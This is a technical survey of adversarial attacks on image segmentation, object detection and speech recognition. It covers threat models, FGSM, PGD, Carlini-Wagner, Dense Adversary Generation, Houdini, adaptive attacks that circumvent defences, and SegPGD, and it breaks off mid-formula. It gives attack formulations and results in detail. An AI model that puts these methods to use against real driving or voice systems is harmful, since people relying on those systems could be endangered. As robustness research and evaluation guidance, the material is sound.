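# Adversarial attacks on image segmentation, object detection and speech recognition, and how the defences are classified

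## What an adversarial example is, and what the three kinds of model produce

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, such as a few steps of brightness per pixel in a photograph or faint noise under a recorded sentence. A person still sees the same street or hears the same words, while the model labels the road as sky, misses every pedestrian or transcribes a sentence that nobody spoke. Such errors matter wherever a model's output triggers an action, as in a driving system or a voice assistant. Researchers can also use adversarial examples to measure a model's worst case, which ordinary testing rarely reaches. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries.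 A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding that failure, whereas an attacker computes the failing input directly.

Researchers were fooling linear spam filters with altered e-mails by 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a paper on deep networks that classify images. Most of the theory still comes from image classification, where the model returns one label per picture. Models that segment images, detect objects or recognise speech return hundreds or millions of connected outputs for one input, and the classification methods need some changes to work well on these models.

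### What the attacker knows and may change

An attack can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what counts as success and how far the input may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard terms for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the training data, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who can't compute gradients directly can estimate them from repeated queries, or can compute the adversarial example on a substitute model. Such an example often fools the real model too, which is called transfer.

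The white-box assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues base this on the cryptographic principle that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker chose in advance. A successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that, for this reason, papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results, which are harder to achieve, and papers proposing defences tend to test against untargeted attacks, which are harder to resist.

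The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually state it as a bound on a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation δ, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual choices:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps.
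- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ. It can stay small even when very many pixels each change a little.
- L0 counts the pixels that change at all and ignores by how much.

None of these norms measures human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner concede. An image shifted by one pixel looks the same to a person but is far from the original in every norm. Carlini and colleagues still defend using norms, arguing that a model that fails under a small norm-bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too, although the reverse does not hold. Work on audio often measures the change in decibels relative to the recording instead. An adversarial patch has no norm limit, so the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a confined area.

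Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image or recording. An attacker can also use a sample of inputs to compute a universal perturbation, a single change that works on most other inputs too. The attacker can therefore prepare it before knowing which input the model will receive.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Write x for the clean input, y for its correct output, L for a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε for the budget. One standard formulation fixes the budget and looks for the most damage:

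maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that achieves it. With C(x) for the model's answer and t for the target, it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid input, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The fixed-budget version gives a figure such as "accuracy at 8/255", which makes models easy to compare. The smallest-change version gives a distance for each input, which shows which images are close to an error. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so although a successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

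### The fast gradient sign method

The quickest approximate solution treats the loss as a straight line near x. If g is the gradient of L with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget the attacker may set every δᵢ independently anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

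x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss against the target t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

A purely linear score shows why such small steps add up. Take a weighted sum over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. If every input shifts by 8/255, about 0.0314, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by

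0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

In a two-class model that turns the score into a probability with the logistic function, 4.7 is enough to go from 9% confidence in a class to 91%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its contributions cancel: if all the weights have equal magnitude, random signs typically move the score by only about 0.012, nearly 400 times less. The attack gains its strength from the number of inputs, which is why high-resolution images and long recordings offer no safety by themselves. (The figure of 4.7 assumes that no pixel already sits at pure black or white, where it could move only one way.)

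Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a case in which the linear approximation gives the exact worst perturbation. With a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deep maxout network trained on the ten-digit MNIST set misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with 97.6% average confidence. This budget is large by later standards, though the digits remain readable.

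They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The attack has held up better than that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces on which a network is exactly linear and found that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses more of them than a path in a random direction does, the opposite of what the hypothesis assumes. But Carlini and Wagner had found that the score of the target class changes almost linearly on the way from a clean image to an adversarial one. Both findings can be right, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. Still, one long step along the initial gradient is a crude search. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a set of natural photographs, for budgets from 2 to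 32 brightness steps, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference to the error rate.

### Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the budget. For L∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of its original and then to the valid range. For L2 the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks δ whenever it grows too long.

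Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that projected gradient descent (PGD) is a dependable way to search for adversarial examples. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small ten-class datasets. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns classifiers with ten outputs, and they did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

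Carlini and Wagner work on the smallest-change problem. The condition C(x + δ) = t is a yes-or-no matter that gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they replace it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

with f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. The L2 attack squares the size term. With κ at zero, f falls to zero exactly when no other class scores higher than the target, and then only the size of δ remains to be reduced. A larger κ requires a wider margin, which produces more confident errors that transfer better. To keep colour values valid without clipping, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w. A binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack still succeeds, because too large a c makes the optimiser prioritise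 reaching the target class over keeping δ small.

Of seven candidates for f, the worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had used most. It produced perturbations three times as large as the best candidate did. Its gradient is tiny near a clean image and large near the decision boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. With the better loss, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

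### What the three kinds of model output

A segmentation model assigns a class to each pixel. For a street scene of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels and 19 classes, it computes nearly 40 million scores, then keeps the highest-scoring class at each of the 2.1 million pixels. The usual measure of quality is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels labelled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labelled as that class in at least one of them. If 1,000 pixels are pedestrian, and the model marks 900 as pedestrian and gets 800 of those right, the IoU is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800), or about 73%. The mIoU averages the IoUs with equal weight for every class, so losing all the pedestrians lowers it as much as losing an equally well-segmented road that covers a hundred times the area.

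An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its outline. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes at every position of a grid over the image, often with an "objectness" score for whether anything is there. Both kinds predict many overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident box, discards others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box remaining. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object, so they don't need NMS.

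Researchers score a detector by going down its list of boxes for one class, from most to least confident. A box counts as correct if it sufficiently overlaps a true object that no earlier box has matched, and the threshold is often an intersection over union of at least 0.5. At each point on the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision, and its mean over classes is the mAP. The ranking matters to attackers because an invented box does much harm only if its confidence places it above correct ones, whereas hiding an object always lowers recall.

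A speech recogniser takes a waveform, commonly 16,000 samples per second, and cuts it into short overlapping frames, around 100 per second. The text has far fewer characters than the audio has frames, and nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model therefore outputs, for each frame, a probability for each character and for a "blank". Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so c, c, blank, a, t, t becomes "cat". Ten frames can spell "cat" in 1,716 different ways, called alignments. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the summed probabilities of all these alignments, and it has a gradient with respect to every sample of the waveform.

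Other recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, write the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the audio and the tokens already written. An early mistake can therefore cause more errors later in the sentence. Both designs are usually scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. If "turn the light off" is transcribed as "turn that light", there is one substitution and one deletion in four words, so the WER is 50%. The WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a low WER measured against the sentence they chose, instead of the true transcript.

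### Why many linked outputs change the problem

A segmentation can be wrong at 10% of its pixels or at 99%, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The smallest change that succeeds is therefore undefined until we decide how much error counts as success. All the outputs also share one perturbation. Changing one input pixel alters the scores of many pixels around it, and a change that flips the label of one may push its neighbour back towards the correct class.

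Attacks are harder to optimise because the scores researchers care about, mIoU, mAP and WER, depend on discrete steps (picking the top class, discarding boxes, counting words) and provide no useful gradient. The attacker has to optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the score, but a higher loss can come with less damage to the score. Suppose an attack on 100 pixels uses the sum of cross-entropies. Driving 10 pixels to a probability of one in ten billion for their true class yields a loss of about 230, even if the other 90 stay correct. Getting all 100 pixels slightly wrong, with a probability of 0.3 left on the true class, yields only 120. Maximising the loss therefore favours the first result, which gets a tenth as many pixels wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in tests of classifiers and call such losses inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect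 optimiser would fail with them. Dense Adversary Generation, a 2017 attack, addresses the problem by dropping each pixel or region from the loss once the model gets it wrong.

Detectors use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. If an attacker suppresses only the most confident box on a car, NMS keeps the next most confident box and the car stays detected. The attacker has to suppress every box that covers the object, at several scales at once, and Vassilev and colleagues give this as the reason detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers. A targeted attack also needs a complete target, which is a class for every pixel in segmentation, or a sentence short enough to fit the frames of the recording in speech recognition.

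The measurement of robustness in segmentation and detection has lagged behind that in image classification. In May 2025, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presented itself as the first unified robustness benchmark for the two tasks, and it found no earlier large-scale studies of robustness in either.

### Defences, and attacks that adapt to them

There are four kinds of defence. Model hardening changes the training or the architecture so that small perturbations have less effect on the output. Input cleaning alters the image or recording before it reaches the model, for instance by compressing it, to try to remove the perturbation. Attack detection flags suspect inputs without trying to process them correctly. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the certified output.

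Unless a defence comes with a proof, the evidence for it is only as strong as the attacks it has withstood. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, largely because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Attackers have standard ways around this. If a cleaning step has no gradient, the attacker runs it as usual on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth approximation, often the identity function. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

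Tramèr and colleagues used such known tools on thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive tests, but these typically reused an attack built for an earlier defence. For object detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found mixed results: adaptive attacks easily bypassed a patch defence called SAC, while another, PAD, remained robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle of proposed and broken defences, and notes limits even in the defences that have survived. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation, while the certificates of one common method typically cover only changes below the size a person would notice.

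## Two attacks of 2017 that covered several tasks: Dense Adversary Generation and Houdini

Two 2017 papers adapted attacks on image classifiers to models with many linked outputs. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) presented Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which handles the many outputs by treating a segmented image or a list of detected objects as a large set of ordinary classifications and attacking them all at once. *Houdini* (Cisse, Adi et al., 2017) mainly addressed the gap between a model's training loss and the score used to judge it, such as mean intersection over union (mIoU) or word error rate (WER). It built a loss around that score and applied it to segmentation, speech recognition and human pose estimation.

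### Dense Adversary Generation, step by step

DAG starts by listing everything in the image that the model classifies separately. Xie and colleagues call these items targets, a usage unrelated to the term "targeted attack". In segmentation, every pixel is a target. In a two-stage detector, the targets are boxes that the first stage proposes. Here tₙ is the nth target, lₙ is its true class, and s(x, tₙ, c) is the raw score the model gives to class c at that target.

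The attacker first picks a wrong class for every target. For each image they draw a random permutation of the class list that leaves no class in its own place, and use it to turn each true class lₙ into a wrong class l′ₙ. All the pixels of a dog therefore get the same wrong class, perhaps "train". If each pixel drew its own, neighbouring pixels would push their shared perturbation in conflicting directions. The loss sums the difference between the two scores over all targets:

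L(x) = Σₙ [s(x, tₙ, lₙ) − s(x, tₙ, l′ₙ)]

Lowering L reduces the scores of the true classes and raises those of the wrong ones. The use of raw scores avoids the tiny gradients that Carlini and Wagner had found with cross-entropy. Each iteration k then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current image xₖ and keep only the targets that it still classifies correctly, called the active set.
2. Sum the gradients over the active set: rₖ = Σ ∇[s(xₖ, tₙ, l′ₙ) − s(xₖ, tₙ, lₙ)].
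3. Rescale the sum to r′ₖ = (0.5 / ‖rₖ‖∞) · rₖ, so that the colour value that changes most moves by half of one of its 255 steps.
4. Add r′ₖ to the image.

The loop ends when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations in segmentation and 150 in detection. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

DAG computes each update only from the active set, the targets (pixels, in segmentation) that are still classified correctly. A target leaves the set when the model assigns it any wrong class, even one the attacker didn't pick, and rejoins if it returns to its true class. The picked class only guides the direction of the perturbation, so DAG in this form is an untargeted attack.

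The loop does not limit the total perturbation. Each iteration can move a colour value by up to half a brightness step, so 200 iterations could move it by up to 100 steps. Most runs stopped much earlier. On FCN-VGG, a segmentation network built on the VGG image classifier, runs averaged 54 iterations, and the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.0029 of the colour range, or about three quarters of one brightness step.

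### Why a detector can escape

A two-stage detector computes its boxes from the image, so altering the image alters the boxes too. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only the boxes proposed for the clean image, the detector could propose different boxes for the altered image and classify those correctly. An attacker can't target every possible box, because the number of boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels.

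Dense Adversary Generation attacks a much denser set of proposals than the detector normally keeps. The first stage of Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the paper, applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) to its proposals with an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.90 discards only near-duplicates and increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Most boxes that the detector might propose later are then only a few pixels from one the attack has already covered, and a misclassification usually carries over to such close neighbours. The attacker keeps only the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class is above 0.1.

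This is a heuristic, since DAG only tries to fool the boxes in its set, but it worked in Xie and colleagues' tests. Higher thresholds lowered the mAP under attack, though the attack took more iterations. They also concluded that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, but their iteration counts only partly support this. Among the smaller networks, attacking the detector took 47 iterations on average and attacking the segmentation network took 32, but among the networks built on VGG, the detector took 41 and the segmentation network 54.

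### Results on the attacked networks

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The mIoU of FCN-VGG fell from 65.49% to 4.09% on 736 images, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG fell from 69.14% to 5.92% on 4,952 images. Fewer than 1% of images still had correctly classified targets when DAG reached its iteration limit.

For simplicity, they did not attack background targets. This may explain most of the 4% mIoU that remains in segmentation. If a network still segments the background with an IoU of 85% but misses all 20 object classes, its mIoU is 85/21, or about 4%.

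A control experiment showed that the pattern of the perturbation matters much more than its size. Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which moved the changes without altering their values. FCN-VGG then scored 65.47% and the detector 68.68%, almost the same as on clean images.

They also noticed that detectors trained on more data lost more accuracy under attack. Faster R-CNN built on the smaller ZFNet classifier fell from 58.70% to 3.61% when trained on one year of Pascal VOC, and from 61.07% to 1.95% when trained on two years. The two VGG-based detectors showed the same pattern, but the segmentation networks ended at about 4% whichever training set they had used, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

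### Transfer between networks and tasks

Xie and colleagues then applied each perturbation to networks other than the one they had used to compute it. The table shows some of their results, measured in mIoU for segmentation networks and mAP for detectors. The "backbone" is the image classifier on which the network is built.

| Perturbation from | Network attacked | What they share | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
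|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Same, with more training data | Design and backbone | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| FCN-VGG | Same, with more training data | Design and backbone | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, VGG | Task and backbone | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | Task | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | Task and detector design | 69.14 | 66.01 |
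| FCN-VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG | Backbone | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | FCN-VGG | Backbone | 54.87 | 43.06 |

Perturbations transferred better between networks that shared a backbone than between networks that shared a task. A perturbation computed to spoil the segmentation of one VGG network lowered a VGG detector's score by more than 12 points, but lowered the score of a segmentation network built on ResNet-101 by only about 2 points. Overlapping training data does not appear to explain the strong transfer in the first two rows. Xie and colleagues tested two ZFNet detectors that had no training images in common, and perturbations computed on one still cut the other's mAP from 56.03% to 25.40%.

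Adding together perturbations from several networks made Dense Adversary Generation transfer better to unfamiliar architectures. The paper's explanation is that different architectures respond to roughly orthogonal perturbations, so each component fools its own network without interfering with the other components. On R-FCN, a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, perturbations from ZFNet and VGG detectors lowered the mAP from 78.06% to 74.68% and 72.78% respectively, and their sum lowered it to 67.25%. A sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, lowered the same detector's mAP from 80.20% to 64.52% on a set of 110 images. The gain was much smaller for segmentation, where adding a second perturbation lowered the mIoU of DeepLab with ResNet-101 only from 73.76% to 73.01%.

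The sums are also larger than the individual perturbations. The four-way sum had a root-mean-square size of 0.0040, compared with 0.0015 to 0.0029 for the individual ones. Shuffled sums did almost no damage, so size alone can't explain the effect. But the experiments don't include an individual perturbation enlarged to the same size, so they can't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of greater size.

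Later work addressed both the weak transfer between models and attackers' reliance on it. According to *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), an attack called UEA produces examples that fool both two-stage and one-stage detectors. *SegTrans* (2025) focuses on transfer between segmentation models. An attacker who can query the model may not need transfer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's final answers. With at most 50 queries, it beat the next-best method's success rate on segmentation by over 31.5%.

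### Houdini: putting the task score into the loss

DAG counts misclassified pixels and boxes, whereas users judge a model by mIoU, mAP or WER. Theorists have worked out how the usual training losses for classifiers relate to accuracy. Cisse and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is known for the losses used in segmentation or speech recognition, so raising the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss may not raise the WER.

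The clearest illustration of Houdini comes from pose estimation, in which a network locates a person's joints and the score is the share of joints placed within half a head's length of the correct position. These networks train on the squared error of a heat map for each joint. After 100 iterations, an attack on this training loss had reduced the score from 89.4% to 24.12%, while Houdini had reduced it to 0.57%.

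To define Houdini, write g(x, y) for the score that a model gives to a complete output y, which in speech recognition comes from summing over every alignment of a text. Let y be the correct output, ŷ the output the model predicts, and ℓ(ŷ, y) the task loss, such as the WER, which is zero for a perfect answer. Houdini is

ℓ_H = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor measures how far the wrong output is ahead of the right one. Call the margin m = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). The factor is ½ when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the wrong output pulls ahead.

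Houdini multiplies the task loss, which is never negative, by a probability, so it can't exceed the task loss. Suppose ŷ has a WER of 50%. If ŷ and the correct text have equal scores, Houdini is 0.25. If ŷ scores higher by 2, the probability is 0.977 and Houdini is 0.49, close to the WER. As long as ŷ is the model's actual output, any Houdini value the attacker reaches is a lower bound on the task loss. The CTC loss provides no such bound, since it can grow without any word changing.

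Unlike the WER, Houdini also has a simple gradient. Differentiating the probability gives the normal bell curve:

∂ℓ_H/∂g(x, y) = −C · e^(−m²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

∂ℓ_H/∂g(x, ŷ) = +C · e^(−m²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

with C = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and zero for every other possible output. Ordinary backpropagation carries these two values back to the pixels or the sound, and the attacker can use the result in the fast gradient sign method or in an iterative attack.

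An older surrogate, the probit loss, also tracks the task score closely, but it averages over many randomly altered copies of the network. When Cisse and colleagues tried it with 20 copies, it caused slightly more character errors than Houdini but took 20 times as much computation, and listeners could tell every one of its recordings from the original.

If the model is right at the start of an untargeted attack, ŷ equals y, so the task loss and the gradient are both zero. The attacker must therefore replace ŷ with another output, such as the one with the second-highest score. The lower bound then applies to the task loss of this substitute, and applies to the model's actual task loss only once the model outputs the substitute.

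The gradient also shows that the task score has less influence than the formula suggests. With one margin for the whole output, the two derivatives combine to

∇ₓℓ_H = C · e^(−m²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · ∇ₓ[g(x, ŷ) − g(x, y)]

Everything before the last gradient is a single positive number, which has no effect on an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient or divides the gradient by its length. For a fixed ŷ, such an attack raises the score of one wrong output relative to the correct one, much as DAG does for each pixel. The task score then matters only through the choice of ŷ. In pose estimation that choice reflects the task score, because Cisse and colleagues picked the best-scoring position outside the tolerated distance. But in their untargeted speech experiments, they used "Forty Two" as ŷ for every recording.

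### What Houdini achieved in segmentation

Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, a segmentation network, on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes. They compared Houdini with the network's training loss, per-pixel cross-entropy. Halving the mIoU in an untargeted attack took a root-mean-square change of 0.0026 of the colour range with Houdini and 0.0037 with cross-entropy, so Houdini's perturbation was about 30% smaller. When both attacks ran until they converged or reached 300 iterations, the change was 0.0095 with Houdini and 0.0117 with cross-entropy.

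Targeted attacks also worked, making the network output the segmentation of a different street scene and, in one case, the outline of a cartoon character. In these attacks, Houdini's advantage disappeared by the end of the run, with perturbations of 0.0392 against 0.0389 for cross-entropy. In the 2017 reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Houdini*, one referee found a clear benefit in speech recognition but no large difference in the image tasks. Another concluded that the two losses performed similarly in the image tasks, and the segmentation figures support both referees on this point.

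### What Houdini achieved in speech recognition

For speech, Cisse and colleagues trained a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 with the CTC loss and attacked it on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The model takes spectrograms as input, and ε limits the change to each input value. The model's WER was 12% on clean recordings.

| Budget ε | WER with CTC loss (%) | WER with Houdini (%) |
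|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 46.5 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 66.5 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 85.4 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 96.1 |

At the smallest budget, Houdini's WER is 2.3 times that of the CTC attack. The relative gap is larger when measured as the increase over the clean WER of 12%, which is 34.5 points for Houdini and 8 for the CTC attack. The experiment doesn't isolate the task score as the cause, because ŷ was always "Forty Two", so Houdini also moves towards one specific wrong text, while the CTC attack only moves away from the right one.

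The character error rates reported with these results are oddly low. At the largest budget the rate is 12%, or about 0.7 wrong characters per word if a word averages five or six characters including its space. Those errors could affect about 70% of the words, well short of the reported 96%, unless many of them fall on spaces. The comparison between the two losses is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

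Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test to find out whether people could hear the change. In this test, a listener hears the original and the altered recording, then a copy of one of them, and says which one was copied. About 100 people judged 100 recordings, with at least nine people per recording, and 53.73% of the answers were right, where guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant. With 900 independent answers, however, 53.73% would be about 2.2 standard errors above chance, which most researchers would count as significant. Answers by the same listener aren't independent, so the true margin is less certain, but the audible difference is small either way.

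They quote the same percentage for examples made with ε = 0.05, so the test provides little evidence about the recordings that raised the WER to 96%. One NIPS referee heard a buzz in the sample files and suspected that the conversion from spectrogram back to sound caused it. If the unaltered clips went through the same conversion, the buzz may have made the two versions harder to tell apart.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks on speech mostly produce garbled text, which is of little use to an attacker. Cisse and colleagues tried to produce chosen sentences by repeatedly adjusting the recording, but this worked only when the chosen sentence sounded similar to the original. They steered "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" towards "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When they chose a phonetically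 distant sentence, the transcript became wrong but did not come close to the target. The limitation came from their method, since Carlini and Wagner soon produced any phrase they chose, starting from the ordinary CTC loss.

Cisse and colleagues also played some recordings to Google's voice transcription on an Android phone, without access to the system's weights. It transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They printed only a few such examples and gave no success rate, so the test shows that attacks can transfer between speech systems but not how often they do.

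### What the two attacks optimise and leave unsolved

DAG gives every pixel equal weight, while mIoU gives every class equal weight, so DAG's weighting may not favour the pixels that would lower mIoU most. DAG avoids this problem by continuing until nearly every pixel is misclassified, when mIoU is close to zero under any weighting. An attacker with a small fixed budget may be unable to get every pixel misclassified and has to choose which ones to target. Later attacks address this by weighting each pixel. Houdini works with a fixed budget, but its loss depends on a single wrong output, which the attacker has to choose well.

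No direct comparison shows which of the two attacks is stronger. Cisse and colleagues describe DAG as an attack on the training loss, but it uses raw score differences and drops pixels that are already misclassified. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) presents their Cityscapes results as a comparison with DAG, but the baseline was plain cross-entropy, so Houdini's lead over that baseline is little evidence of how it compares with DAG. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) left Houdini out of their benchmark in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* because they found no public implementation.

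The benchmark by Rony and colleagues included DAG and gives some support to its design. It looked for the smallest L∞ perturbation that caused at least 99% of the labelled pixels to be misclassified. The released DAG code uses the same threshold, because attacks rarely cause every pixel to be misclassified. In tests on Cityscapes with the DeepLabV3+ network, projected gradient descent (PGD) on the cross-entropy failed to reach 99% on at least half of the images at any budget, while DAG succeeded with a median perturbation of about 6/255.

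DAG's main weakness in the same benchmark is that it keeps adding gradients until it can stop and never tries to shrink the resulting perturbation. Rony and colleagues' own attack, ALMA prox, minimises the perturbation's norm and needed a median of only 0.24/255 on the same network, about 25 times less than DAG. It took 500 passes through the model per image, compared with an average of about 62 for DAG. A defender who measured this network's robustness with DAG alone would have overestimated it by the same factor of 25. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks in the benchmark produces valid 8-bit images. Rounding to whole brightness steps would erase any change smaller than half a step, so perturbations as small as 0.24/255 are more a measure of the network's sensitivity than of what an attacker could achieve with a saved image file.

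## Attacks on segmentation that weight each pixel: SegPGD, CosPGD and their successors

The simplest way to attack a segmentation model within a fixed budget is to add up the cross-entropy of all the pixels and run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the sum. This works poorly because pixels that are already misclassified soon dominate the gradient. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to weight the pixels so that the attack concentrates on those the model still classifies correctly.

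### Why plain PGD wastes effort

Suppose a two-class model segments an image of two pixels. It gives the true class a probability of 0.01 at the first pixel, which is already misclassified, and 0.9 at the second, which is still classified correctly. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, so it is 0.99 at the first pixel and 0.1 at the second. Both pixels share one perturbation, so the first influences its direction about ten times as much as the second, although pushing the first pixel further gains the attacker nothing.

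Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, show that the problem is general. They derive upper and lower bounds on the size of the cross-entropy gradient, and both rise steadily as p approaches zero. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because the attack is over once its single output is wrong.

In the benchmark by Rony and colleagues, 40-step PGD with cross-entropy needed a median perturbation budget of 80/255 to make DeepLabV3+ misclassify 99% of pixels on Pascal VOC. With a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, it needed 7.2/255.

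### SegPGD: a weight that changes during the attack

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two sums, one over the pixels that the model currently classifies correctly and one over the rest:

L = [(1 − λ) · Σ(right pixels) Lⱼ + λ · Σ(wrong pixels) Lₖ] / number of pixels

At every step the attacker runs the model, sorts the pixels into the two groups, and takes an ordinary PGD step on this loss. The weight λ depends on the current step t and the total number of steps T:

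λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

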